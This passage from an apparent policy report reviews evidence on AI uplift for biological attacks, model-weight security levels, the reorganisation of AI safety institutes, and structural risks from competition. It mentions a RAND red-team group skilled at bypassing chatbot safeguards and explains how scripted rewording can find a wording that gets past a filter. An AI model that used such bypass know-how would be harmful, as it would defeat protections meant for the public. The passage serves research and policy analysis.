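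### The RAND experiment and its two accounts

By then RAND, working with Gryphon, had run a small study. Casagrande told the Senate that groups with a chatbot had planned the operational side of an attack "significantly better" than groups without one, but that the scientific side of their plans was not significantly different. The following month, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported no significant difference in either the operational or the scientific side.

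The researchers worked in teams of three, playing attackers. Each team had seven weeks, and each member up to 80 hours, to write a plan for one of four scenarios, without doing any laboratory work. The attackers in the scenarios ranged from a doomsday cult to a private military company. In every scenario one team had only the internet, a second also had a chatbot, and a third had the internet and a different chatbot, which made twelve main teams.

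Four experts in biology and four in security graded the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), discussed their disagreements and graded again. RAND then multiplied each plan's biological and operational scores and took the square root, so a high score on one only partly made up for a low score on the other. A plan with scores of 4 and 9 gets 6, compared with 6.5 for an ordinary average.

| Average score (1 to 9) | Internet only | First chatbot | Second chatbot | Both chatbots |
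|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological feasibility | 4.13 | 3.63 | 3.13 | 3.38 |
| Operational feasibility | 3.06 | 3.94 | 2.81 | 3.38 |
| Combined viability | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 | 3.30 |

The operational advantage that Casagrande described appears in these figures, but it is small and comes entirely from the first chatbot. For that chatbot the p-value was 0.14, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. For the two chatbots together it was 0.41. The published data therefore do not support "significantly better". Casagrande had called his account preliminary and gave no numbers. He may have been relying on scores from before the graders' discussions, which lowered the plans' marks by more than half a point on average.

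The results don't support much confidence in the opposite conclusion either, which Mouton and colleagues drew when they wrote that the language models of summer 2023 could not help plan such an attack. Their experiment could only detect a difference of about one point or more, and they estimated that confirming a gap as small as the one they saw would take ten times the sample. The first chatbot also refused many detailed questions, so its result partly reflects its safeguards. The better evidence for their view is that all twelve of these plans were poor and that the chat logs contained nothing that gave a team a meaningful advantage over using the internet.

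RAND added three more teams to one scenario. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or chatbots, and their plans ranked last and third from last among the fifteen. The third was skilled at bypassing chatbots' safeguards and scored highest of all, though fewer experts graded its plan and they did so without the formal discussion. According to RAND, that team owed its score to diligent reading of published research, not to the chatbot or its skill at bypassing safeguards. Who was on a team seems to have mattered more than whether it had a chatbot.

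### OpenAI's trial

On 31 January 2024 OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, which describes a larger trial with 100 people. Half were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use the internet and its GPT-4 model. Each person worked alone on five written research tasks in one supervised session of up to five hours.

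The experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than those without it, and the students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and found no time savings. These results do not show that chatbots help experts more than beginners, because the experts had a research version that answered risky questions without refusing, while the students had an ordinary one.

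In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Matthew Walsh (2024) warned against treating the RAND and OpenAI results as conclusive. With many more participants, differences of the same size could have been significant. Critics had also objected to OpenAI's statistical correction for testing many outcomes at once. Testing more outcomes makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance, so researchers usually require stronger evidence for each. Walsh noted that OpenAI's result would have been significant without the correction. The correction is normal scientific practice, but it protects against false alarms, and a company looking for early signs of a catastrophic danger has at least as much reason to worry about missing a real one. OpenAI acknowledged the problem in general terms and called for research on how large an effect should cause concern.

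Gryphon's specialists also wrote OpenAI's tasks and marking scheme, and one of them did the first round of grading. Two of RAND's eight graders came from Gryphon too. Because one consultancy contributed to all the best-known early evaluations, the teams' agreement on how to frame the problem is weaker evidence than it would be if they had been independent.

### Tacit knowledge and other objections

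Some of the specialists who disagreed had been studying weapons programmes since long before chatbots existed. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, of George Mason University, had interviewed former scientists from the American and Soviet programmes. She told Matsakis that each step towards a weapon needs different, highly trained people, including specialists in the particular pathogen. Much of what they know is tacit, meaning they learned it by working in a laboratory and could not fully write it down. Such knowledge matters in every field, but especially in biology, because living material is fragile. If she is right, a chatbot could help with the written information a weapon requires, but the lack of tacit knowledge would remain the larger obstacle.

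Michael Montague, who worked at Inglesby's centre, argued that nobody can predict how a new pathogen will behave in a human population. Virologists still can't reliably foresee the effect of each new strain of COVID-19. This unpredictability would discourage an attacker who wanted a controllable weapon, but it is less likely to deter one who doesn't care about the outcome.

Alexander Titus (2023), formerly the Defense Department's first principal director for biotechnology, called for a comparison between the models and the internet. He wrote that whenever he met people testing the models, he asked how much of the information was already online, and that to his knowledge nobody had checked. He submitted this to the same Senate forum at which Casagrande described the RAND experiment, so even some people close to the subject had not heard of that experiment.

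Most of the discussion came from AI developers and the biosecurity community. Titus thought economists, ethicists, doctors, lawyers and social scientists should also help weigh the possible harms of restricting AI in biology, such as delayed medicines and lost harvests. Matsakis had found that AI researchers who worried about biological weapons rarely mentioned the arguments of people like Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. The misuse framing had drawn in biologists who could test a model more quickly than researchers who studied why past weapons programmes struggled.

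Casagrande replied mostly that the models were improving extremely fast and were already better at science than he had expected. In response to the tacit-knowledge argument, Esvelt and colleagues agreed that the need for practical skill had historically held people back, but thought a chatbot might stand in for an experienced tutor and automation might eventually reduce the amount of skilled handwork. They also accepted, citing RAND and OpenAI, that current models did not seem to increase the risk significantly. By February 2024, the two sides were fairly close in their views of the present risk, but differed on whether tacit knowledge would remain a barrier as the models improved.

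SecureBio tried to measure tacit knowledge with the Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025. Many of its questions describe or show an experiment that has gone wrong and ask what happened. Richard Moulange, a biosecurity policy specialist, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that expert virologists with internet access scored 22% on questions in their own specialities, while the best AI model of early 2025 scored about 45%. He thought this refuted the claim that tacit knowledge would always be an insurmountable barrier, and he was frustrated that many security scholars had never heard of the test.

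He conceded that it does not cover physical skills such as handling a pipette. The result is strong evidence that much of what experts regarded as know-how can be put into words. Only a laboratory experiment could show whether a beginner could act on those words.

### Trials since 2025

In July 2024, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory began assessing how GPT-4o could help people with standard laboratory tasks, as Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues (2024) reported in *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*. Anthropic ran its own trials on beginners in 2025 and found that AI notably helped them plan how to acquire a weapon, which contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Such studies were very small, often with eight to ten participants. The same year, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued from examples in a RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation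 AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, that models could already guide a motivated user. RAND had now published both the best-known finding of no effect and one of the firmest claims that the danger had arrived, based on systems separated by roughly a year of model development.

Two much larger studies appeared in February 2026, and their results seem at first to conflict. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 beginners on eight sets of computer-based problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to several leading models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, the beginners with models beat the experts, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often did better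 still, so the beginners were not getting the most out of them. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 beginners in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked on five tasks, such as measuring liquids accurately and keeping cells alive, which together modelled the skills used in making a virus. They had no instructor and no written protocol. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the leading chatbots with the safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used a chatbot.

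On the main measure, completing all three central tasks, four of the 77 people with chatbots succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The chatbot group did a little better on other measures. More of them succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%), and they got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. An analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that a chatbot made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so chatbots could also have hindered people.

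The trial had much less statistical power than its designers wanted. They had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the chatbot group to finish the central tasks, and outside forecasters had guessed 12% and 27%. When almost everyone fails, even a real doubling of the success rate is hard to detect. Chatbots might also have helped more if people had known how to use them. In the chatbot group, 40% never uploaded an image of their work, though the heavier users did no better at growing cells.

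The laboratory trial produced evidence for both sides of the debate over tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, which suggests that watching someone do a task teaches things that text does not. But growing cells was expected to be the hard part, a skill people learn from a mentor, and more than half of the internet group managed it without one. The chatbots were weaker at choosing the right pieces of DNA and reagents, a task that seems to require only information, and frequently gave wrong answers.

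The two studies are compatible because one measured on-screen answers and the other measured laboratory work. A chatbot can greatly improve answers but only slightly improve laboratory work if most failures happen when people try to put knowledge into practice. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley predicted this pattern, and the laboratory trial is the best public evidence for it so far. However, the trial tested models from mid-2025, and the errors that hurt the chatbot group most were errors of knowledge, which later models are likely to make less often.

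Published evidence has lagged behind the technology throughout. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 experts. One participant noted that the research shaping policy that year was published in 2024 and used models created in 2022. Participants still disagreed about how much the need for tacit knowledge would slow an attacker, and the federation advised against assuming either that impressive answers from a model lead to real-world ability or that today's obstacles will last.

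### Natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and states

Nearly all of this work concerns a malicious person with little training and access to a chatbot. Batalis argued that policy should start from the harm instead, because pathogens can hurt people without help from AI. Diseases pass from animals to humans, bacteria become resistant to drugs, and laboratories have accidents. Rules for AI models would prevent only some of this harm, while earlier detection of outbreaks would help whatever the cause. Batalis also complained that nobody had clearly defined which biological outcomes count as the risk, making it hard to design safeguards or test whether they work.

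Laboratory accidents fit especially badly into the usual categories of AI risk. If a well-meaning scientist uses AI to speed up a risky experiment and a pathogen escapes, this is not an AI accident as researchers have defined the term since 2016, because the AI did what its makers and user intended. It is not misuse either, because nobody meant harm. A biosafety officer would recognise the problem at once, but neither framing gives an AI company a reason to consult one.

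State programmes are the larger omission, since the historical record suggests that states have been much more capable of making such weapons than terrorists. Mouton and colleagues counted 36 biological attacks among more than 209,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years, and those 36 killed an average of 0.25 people each. Moulange pointed out that the Soviet Union ran a very large programme that very likely produced viable weapons in quantity, and that its leaders intended to use them in a major war. RAND's experiment dealt only with non-state attackers, and the 2026 trials recruited beginners, whose results are a poor guide to how much AI would help a government's trained staff.

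Esvelt and colleagues distinguished between AI that lowers the barrier for amateurs and AI that raises the ceiling on how much harm experts could do. Among experts, they worried most about the use of specialised tools for designing proteins and other biological parts. OpenAI knew of this distinction and chose to test only access to information about known threats, because it considered that danger more immediate. Testing whether AI raises the ceiling would mean giving experts the best design tools and asking them to produce something more harmful than what exists, which no responsible laboratory would do in public. A chatbot's refusals also do little to stop a government with its own laboratories and models. Treaties, intelligence and the prospect of retaliation restrain such a government, and the specialists in those are mostly diplomats and political scientists.

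## Misuse framing and cybersecurity and national security professionals

Computer security specialists helped develop the misuse framing, while most biosecurity specialists joined the field only once chatbots could answer questions about their subject. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) grew out of a February 2017 workshop in Oxford attended by experts on AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism.

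Security professionals were still a minority among the report's 26 authors. Eleven worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford or the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, two university institutes that studied threats to humanity's survival, and three worked at OpenAI. Bobby Filar and Hyrum Anderson came from the security company Endgame, and Paul Scharre and Gregory Allen from the think tank CNAS. The group also included a few academics from other fields and a technologist from a digital-rights group. Some of the security authors had already taken up AI. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that a 2017 report by Allen and a co-author had covered similar ground, with more attention to US national security, so the misuse framing doesn't explain his interest.

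### Digital, physical and political security

Brundage and colleagues defined malicious use loosely, as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. They divided it into threats to digital security (attacks on computers and their users), physical security (attacks with or on machines such as drones and cars) and political security (surveillance, propaganda and faked video).

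Brundage and colleagues' main argument about digital security was that attackers had always had to choose between many crude attacks and a few good ones. For example, a fraudster might work 40 hours a week (the numbers here are invented). Researching one victim and writing a convincing email takes an hour and works one time in ten, so the week yields four victims. A crude email sent to 40,000 people that fools one in 10,000 also yields four. If software can do the research and writing, the fraudster can send 40,000 convincing emails and may get 4,000 victims. By the same reasoning, they expected more attackers, since people without the skill or the staff could now attempt such frauds. They also expected new kinds of attack, such as swarms of thousands of tiny drones that no team could steer by hand.

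*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* said the political dangers were greatest in authoritarian states. It therefore counted a government that uses AI to watch and repress its own citizens as a malicious user, along with criminals and terrorists.

### What security specialists knew how to do

A safety engineer can often treat a fault that occurs one time in 10,000 as rare, but a security engineer can't, because an attacker will look for it. Suppose a chatbot's safeguards fail on one in 10,000 wordings of a dangerous request. An ordinary user will probably never see a failure, but a script that tries 10,000 random wordings has a 63% chance of finding at least one that gets through, and its owner can then reuse or sell it.

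Since nobody can defend against everything, security specialists start from a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they want, what resources they have and how they might get in. A firm that worries about teenage hackers needs different defences from one that worries about a foreign intelligence agency.

Cybersecurity professionals also had a convention for handling dangerous knowledge. Under responsible disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw in a product tells the maker privately and publishes only after the maker has had a chance to fix it. Brundage and colleagues asked whether AI needed a similar confidential channel. Machine-learning researchers at the time published nearly everything, and the report raised several alternatives: assessing some results for risk before publication, sharing others only with trusted organisations, and letting customers use a model on a company's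 servers without giving them the model itself.

Brundage and colleagues also warned in the report against using the risk of misuse as an excuse for more secrecy than the danger requires, for instance when the real motive is commercial. They wrote that people who withhold research should give their reasons publicly.

### Guarding a model's weights

Selling access to a model while keeping it private became normal practice among the leading companies, which gave security specialists something specific to protect. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they encode its abilities. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) cited a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, while running such a model costs less than half a cent for about 750 words. Someone who steals the weights avoids nearly all of the expense and can also remove the safeguards.

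RAND's team interviewed 32 experts. Six worked on information security for governments, six were prominent in the security industry, eight were senior security staff at leading AI companies and two specialised in insider threats. Security people therefore outnumbered AI people by more than two to one, whereas AI people had outnumbered security people in the 2018 report.

The team first listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery, planting a job candidate and armed break-in. The experts then estimated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how feasible each method was for each of five groups of attackers against an average technology company with ordinary defences. Finally, the team sorted defences into five security levels, one for each group, and assigned each defence to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the method it blocks. Eight of the methods are probably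 out of reach for criminal gangs but feasible for states, so a company that plans only for criminals may never consider them.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, disgruntled employees | Narrow software interface to the weights, two independent layers of security |
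| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated network, eight layers |

Limiting how fast data can leave the building makes model weights harder to steal because the files are large. If a model takes up two terabytes and the hardware lets out at most one megabyte a second, copying it takes about 23 days, during which somebody may notice. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it was extremely useful and caused little inconvenience, while others thought it was ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

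This disagreement was greater at higher security levels. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. But some thought SL3 would be enough against the most capable states, while others thought no system could seriously hinder them. RAND concluded that SL5 could not be achieved in 2024 and would probably require help from the national security community.

Outsiders cannot check some of the evidence. RAND included a few attack methods because several experts testified that states had used them, although there was no public record of it. Many of the national security experts also said that most of the state attacks they knew about had never become public. If so, anyone who relies on published cases will underestimate the danger, but readers have to trust the word of people whose profession benefits from that claim.

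AI companies had already published policies that tied stricter security to more capable models, but those policies did not specify the measures. RAND's security levels (SLs) gave the companies a common vocabulary. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) turned to the ideas behind the models, which are harder to guard because an engineer can memorise them and leave.

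Protecting a model's weights from theft mostly delays attackers. The UK's AI Security Institute found that, on hacking tasks, recent models with public weights matched private models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months. Even if a company prevents every theft, attackers can download a comparable model some months later. That delay could help defenders a great deal if they use it to fix their software, and protection is worth more when a private model is far ahead.

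### Congress, the White House and two careers

The US Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in August 2018, six months after the malicious-use report. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and its vice-chair was Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary. Their final report, in March 2021, warned that the country was unprepared to defend itself or compete in an age of AI. It covered the threats of hacking, disinformation and surveillance, but its main theme was competition with China. The commission saw a race that the United States had to win, whereas Brundage and colleagues had treated races between rival developers as a danger outside their scope.

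The misuse framing probably had little to do with the commission's creation. A more likely cause was China's 2017 announcement that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. Many national security officials therefore came to AI through rivalry between states, and then found that misuse was one of the topics already under discussion.

Ben Buchanan, for example, moved to AI from the study of cyber conflict. He earned a doctorate in war studies at King's College London and wrote *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, on how one state's defensive hacking can look like preparation for attack. In 2017, while at Harvard, he co-wrote an introduction to machine learning for policymakers, which seems to be the "Buchanan and Taylor, 2017" that Brundage and colleagues recommended to officials. He then taught at Georgetown University and led work on AI and cybersecurity at CSET, a think tank there that Open Philanthropy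 had paid to set up. His 2020 CSET paper, "The AI Triad", explained AI to national security readers as a product of algorithms, data and computing power. This division helped officials because a government can stop computer chips at a border much more easily than algorithms. Buchanan joined the Biden White House in 2021, later became its special adviser on AI, and worked on the executive order of October 2023.

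His interest in AI predates the malicious-use report, so the report didn't bring him into the field. His case better fits Myers's finding about biomedical scientists, since machine learning was close to what he already studied.

Some people who already worried about advanced AI moved in the opposite direction, into national security posts. Jason Matheny worked at the Future of Humanity Institute before he ran the research agency of the US intelligence services. He became CSET's first director in 2019, sat on the national security commission, served in the White House and took over RAND in 2022, where he co-wrote the interim version of the model-weights report. Jade Leung, one of the experts RAND consulted, came from the same Oxford governance centre as Zwetsloot and Dafoe. In September 2026 the British government made her a security adviser as well as vice-chair of the AI Security Institute,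 according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

### From safety to security

In November 2023 Britain and the United States had each announced an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. Both renamed theirs in 2025.

Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced the AI Security Institute on 14 February at the Munich Security Conference. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists the risks the institute would study: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, shared with the Home Office, and closer links to the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the national cyber security agency. According to the release, it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Yet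 Kyle said in the release that the institute's work wouldn't change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that its focus had been on security from the start. If they were right, excluding bias ended little existing work and mainly ruled out future work on it.

The American change came on 3 June, when the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) names no topic that the centre would drop. Lutnick complained that others had imposed "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. Even so, most of the tasks he assigned concerned national security. The centre would concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, examine foreign AI systems for hidden backdoors, and help ensure American dominance of international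 standards. The statement uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name.

The reorganisations continued. The British institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described it as keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as they build more powerful agents and calls for regulation grow. In the United States, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, was resigning after three months in the job. By November the centre had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

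### Software flaws in 2026

AI now affects the daily workload of security teams outside these institutions. Software makers and researchers record newly found flaws in a public catalogue. In late July, Claims Journal's *AI Finding Twice as Many Cyber Flaws in 2026* (2026) reported that the year's count was on pace to be roughly double that of 2025. Abdullahi's *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (2026) reported in mid-November that the count had passed 100,000. Greig's *Google* (2026), a story for the news site The Record, gives figures from Google's security analysts of 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August. The analysts found that AI was measurably changing how fast people discover flaws.

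Most of these flaws have been found but are not known to have been exploited. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reported a researcher's view, from the security firm VulnCheck, that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them. Everyone is safer when a defender finds and fixes a flaw, so a doubled count could be good news.

Attacks have also increased. Google's analysts counted 141 flaws that attackers had exploited in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in the whole of 2025. The monthly rate rose by about two thirds, less than the growth in disclosures. The analysts thought attackers might be using AI mainly to study flaws that already had a fix. Once a software maker releases a corrected version, an attacker can compare it with the old one, work out what changed and attack customers who have not yet updated. Responsible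 disclosure depends on those customers having time to update, and AI seems to be shortening that time.

In 2018, Brundage and colleagues predicted automated hacking, so the misuse framing deserves some credit for foresight. But a security team with twice as many flaws to assess would have had to deal with AI even if no one had classed the problem as misuse.

### Secrecy, rivalry and the loss of bias

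Critics say that a security framing changes more than an institute's name. AI Now, a New York research institute critical of the AI industry, responded to the British renaming by arguing that the government was turning towards the use of AI in defence and national security. It added that such use is itself a security threat, because attackers can exploit weaknesses in the most advanced models. Paulo Carvao, at Harvard, criticised the American change more broadly. His *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics* (2025) contrasts an older vision of long-term risk reduction and public accountability with a newer one that puts innovation, speed and global competitiveness first.

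The critics can fairly object that neither announcement mentions governments that use AI to watch or repress their own people, which was central to the 2018 idea of political security. A body that works closely with defence and intelligence agencies is badly placed to treat those agencies as a threat. Bias drops out for a similar reason. A biased system that wrongly denies someone a loan has no attacker, so people using a threat model have no reason to look for the bias.

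In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) replied that other parts of government would deal with bias. He wrote that his department was handling it through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funds ways to reduce discrimination, and through work on AI assurance. He also cited that year's International AI Safety Report on the possibility that danger could come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, so the security label did not exclude misalignment. The institute has since kept up some work on social questions. It features a large study of how AI models persuade people, published in *Science*, next to its work on hacking. This is a decent answer on the institute's research but a less convincing one on bias, because a funding challenge can't demand access to a company's unreleased model.

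American defenders also stressed continuity. FedScoop, a government technology site, wrote in June 2025 that the centre's main role looked "more or less the same". In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a comment for the advocacy group ARI, MacKenzie welcomed the survival of the institute's core mission under a new name and saw it as a sign of bipartisan support.

That judgement has held up poorly on secrecy. In September 2026 the White House had still not released its voluntary framework for testing advanced models, finalised the month before, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The security framing may not be the cause, since a tiny agency that keeps losing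 its directors might publish less whatever it was called.

The national security commission tried to do much of its work in private, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, had to sue for its records. A federal judge ruled in 2019 that freedom-of-information law applied to the commission, and in 2020 that open-meetings law did too. The commission did not ignore civil liberties, though. Its final report included a chapter on privacy, civil liberties and civil rights.

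Computer security and national security have different traditions of secrecy. Under responsible disclosure, a computer security researcher keeps a flaw secret for a while so that the maker can fix it, then publishes. An intelligence agency that finds the same flaw may want to keep it secret for years in order to use it. Brundage and colleagues borrowed mainly from computer security, including its expectation that people who withhold something will explain why. The American centre now answers informally to the White House, and its recent silence looks more like the national security tradition.

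## Structural framing and political science

In what political scientists call a security dilemma, one state's defensive steps make other states less secure, and they respond in kind. For example, an intelligence agency that hoards software flaws may want only to protect its own country. Its rivals cannot see the motive, so they hoard flaws too, and everyone's computers become easier to attack. Nobody in this example is malicious and no system malfunctions. The structural framing allowed discussions of AI risk to include such harms, which political scientists had studied since long before modern AI.

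### The last step in the chain

In their 2019 article, Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that the accident and misuse categories draw attention to the last step in a chain of causes, either the system that behaved unexpectedly or the person who abused it. Policymakers who consider only that step choose remedies such as ethical guidelines for engineers, bans on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culprits. The chain is often much longer, so a government has more places to intervene. They wrote that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what triggered the slide.

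Their main example was the First World War. European armies moved by rail, on timetables that interlocked so tightly that a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped start and widen a war that came largely from defensive decisions and uncertainty. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018), based on an interview with the former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig, had used the same example eight months earlier. When the Kaiser asked whether Germany could fight Russia without involving France, his generals said no, because changing the plan would throw the army into chaos.

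Historians and political scientists still dispute how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged. The example therefore works better as an illustration of a structural cause than as evidence that such causes start wars.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's first AI example was nuclear deterrence. A country deters a nuclear attack only if enough of its weapons would survive to hit back, an ability strategists call a secure second strike. Submarines and mobile missiles provide this because they are hard to find. If AI let a rival combine data well enough to track them, the country might fear losing them all in one blow. In a crisis, it would then have a reason to escalate early, even if its aims were purely defensive. AI would have made war more likely, even if no autonomous weapons were used in it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe said it remained to be seen how plausible this was.

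Computer networks pose a similar problem, which Buchanan called the cybersecurity dilemma, because an agency that wants to be ready for a conflict has to break into its rival's networks in advance. Many analysts worried that AI would help attackers more than defenders and so increase the pressure to break in first. Breaking Defense described another reason to hurry. A cyberweapon depends on particular flaws in its target, so once the target starts fixing them, the weapon's owner has to use it before it stops working.

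AI may not favour attackers, though. Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe modelled the question, and GovAI, Dafoe's Oxford centre, summarised their model in its annual report for 2019. They found that when both sides invest more, the attacker gains at first and the defender gains later. Suppose a program has ten flaws and each side finds any given flaw with the same probability. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. If each side finds 10% of the flaws, the attacker has 0.9 usable flaws on average (10 × 0.1 × 0.9). At 50% the attacker has 2.5, and at 90% the attacker has 0.9 again. AI that helps both sides equally could therefore make networks less safe for some years and safer afterwards.

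The situation in which people work also affects what they do with AI. When an Uber test car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off, fearing that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Better vision software would not have removed the pressure to compete with other companies or to impress the chief executive.

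Legislatures, regulators and courts can change such incentives within a country, but no higher authority can do so between countries. Robert Work, later vice-chair of the national security commission, knew that autonomous weapons carry a serious risk of accidents, but said the United States might still adopt them if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". To prevent this, governments would have to agree on what the problem is and what limits to set, then find ways to monitor and punish violations. Zwetsloot and Dafoe pointed to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as evidence that rivals sometimes manage to do this.

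### Danzig's emergent effects

Danzig had made a related argument to the American military nine months before the Lawfare article. His CNAS report *Technology Roulette* (May 2018) predicts that complex and opaque new technologies will produce "accidents, emergent effects, and sabotage". Accidents and sabotage correspond roughly to the accident and misuse categories. Emergent effects, which are outcomes that nobody designed and that come from systems interacting with each other, are close to structural risk.

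Danzig argued against the idea that the United States becomes safer by staying ahead. Military superiority may deter attacks, but deterrence does not prevent mistakes. New military technology also spreads quickly to other countries, whose safety standards are likely to be lower and less well funded. Each American advance therefore increases the number of dangerous systems and the ways they can interact. He concluded that the United States must help its opponents control their systems through agreed reporting, common contingency plans and treaties, because an accident in a rival's laboratory could affect the United States.

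Some officials were already thinking along these lines. Danzig's report reproduces a checklist that Jason Matheny used before starting a new programme when he headed the intelligence research agency IARPA. It covers whether the agency would regret developing the technology if someone stole it, and how foreign intelligence services might misinterpret the programme. The second question addresses the security dilemma. CNAS launched the report with a panel that included a retired vice-chair of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and research managers from two defence and intelligence agencies.

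Danzig was mostly concerned with error, while Zwetsloot and Dafoe put more weight on incentives, which can lead competent people to take risks they fully understand. The two lines of thought were connected, as Dafoe had thanked Danzig in his 2018 research agenda.

### Five developers

An example with invented numbers illustrates the importance of incentives. Five companies develop advanced AI, and each independently has a 2% chance of causing a disaster in any year, or 0.5% if it is careful. If none is careful, the yearly risk of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6%.

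| Careful developers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk of a disaster | 9.6% | 8.2% | 6.8% | 5.4% | 3.9% | 2.5% |

A company that becomes careful cuts its own risk by three quarters, but the total falls only from 9.6% to 8.2%. Even if it shut down, the other four would still produce a risk of 7.8%. Reducing the total to 2.5% requires all five to become careful.

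Now suppose that a disaster, whoever causes it, would cost each company $50 billion. Careful testing delays new products, so a company that tests carefully while its rivals don't loses $2.5 billion a year in profit to them. Its care lowers the total risk by 1.4 percentage points, which is worth about $0.7 billion a year (1.4% of $50 billion), leaving it $1.8 billion a year worse off. Its managers may accept that for a while out of conviction, but investors will complain, some staff will leave for faster companies, and its customers will have moved to less careful developers. If a new board then drops the policy, the risk goes back to 9.6%.

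If all five companies were careful, none would lose customers to the others, and each would gain about $3.6 billion a year from the lower risk. Everyone prefers this outcome, but it is unstable because a company that quietly went back to its old ways would take $2.5 billion in profit from the rest, while the extra danger would cost it only about $0.7 billion. A fine of $2 billion a year would be enough to stop it. The structural framing recommends this kind of remedy because it changes each company's financial incentives and doesn't depend on any of them being unusually responsible.

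The conclusion depends on the assumption that companies lose customers by being careful. People pay extra for safe cars and baby products, so competition can improve safety in those markets. Competition tends to reduce safety when buyers can't judge how safe a product is, or when it harms people who didn't buy it, and most victims of an AI disaster would not be the developer's customers. A lone company would also profit from being careful if a disaster would cost it more than about $180 billion, but a company worth $100 billion can lose at most $100 billion.

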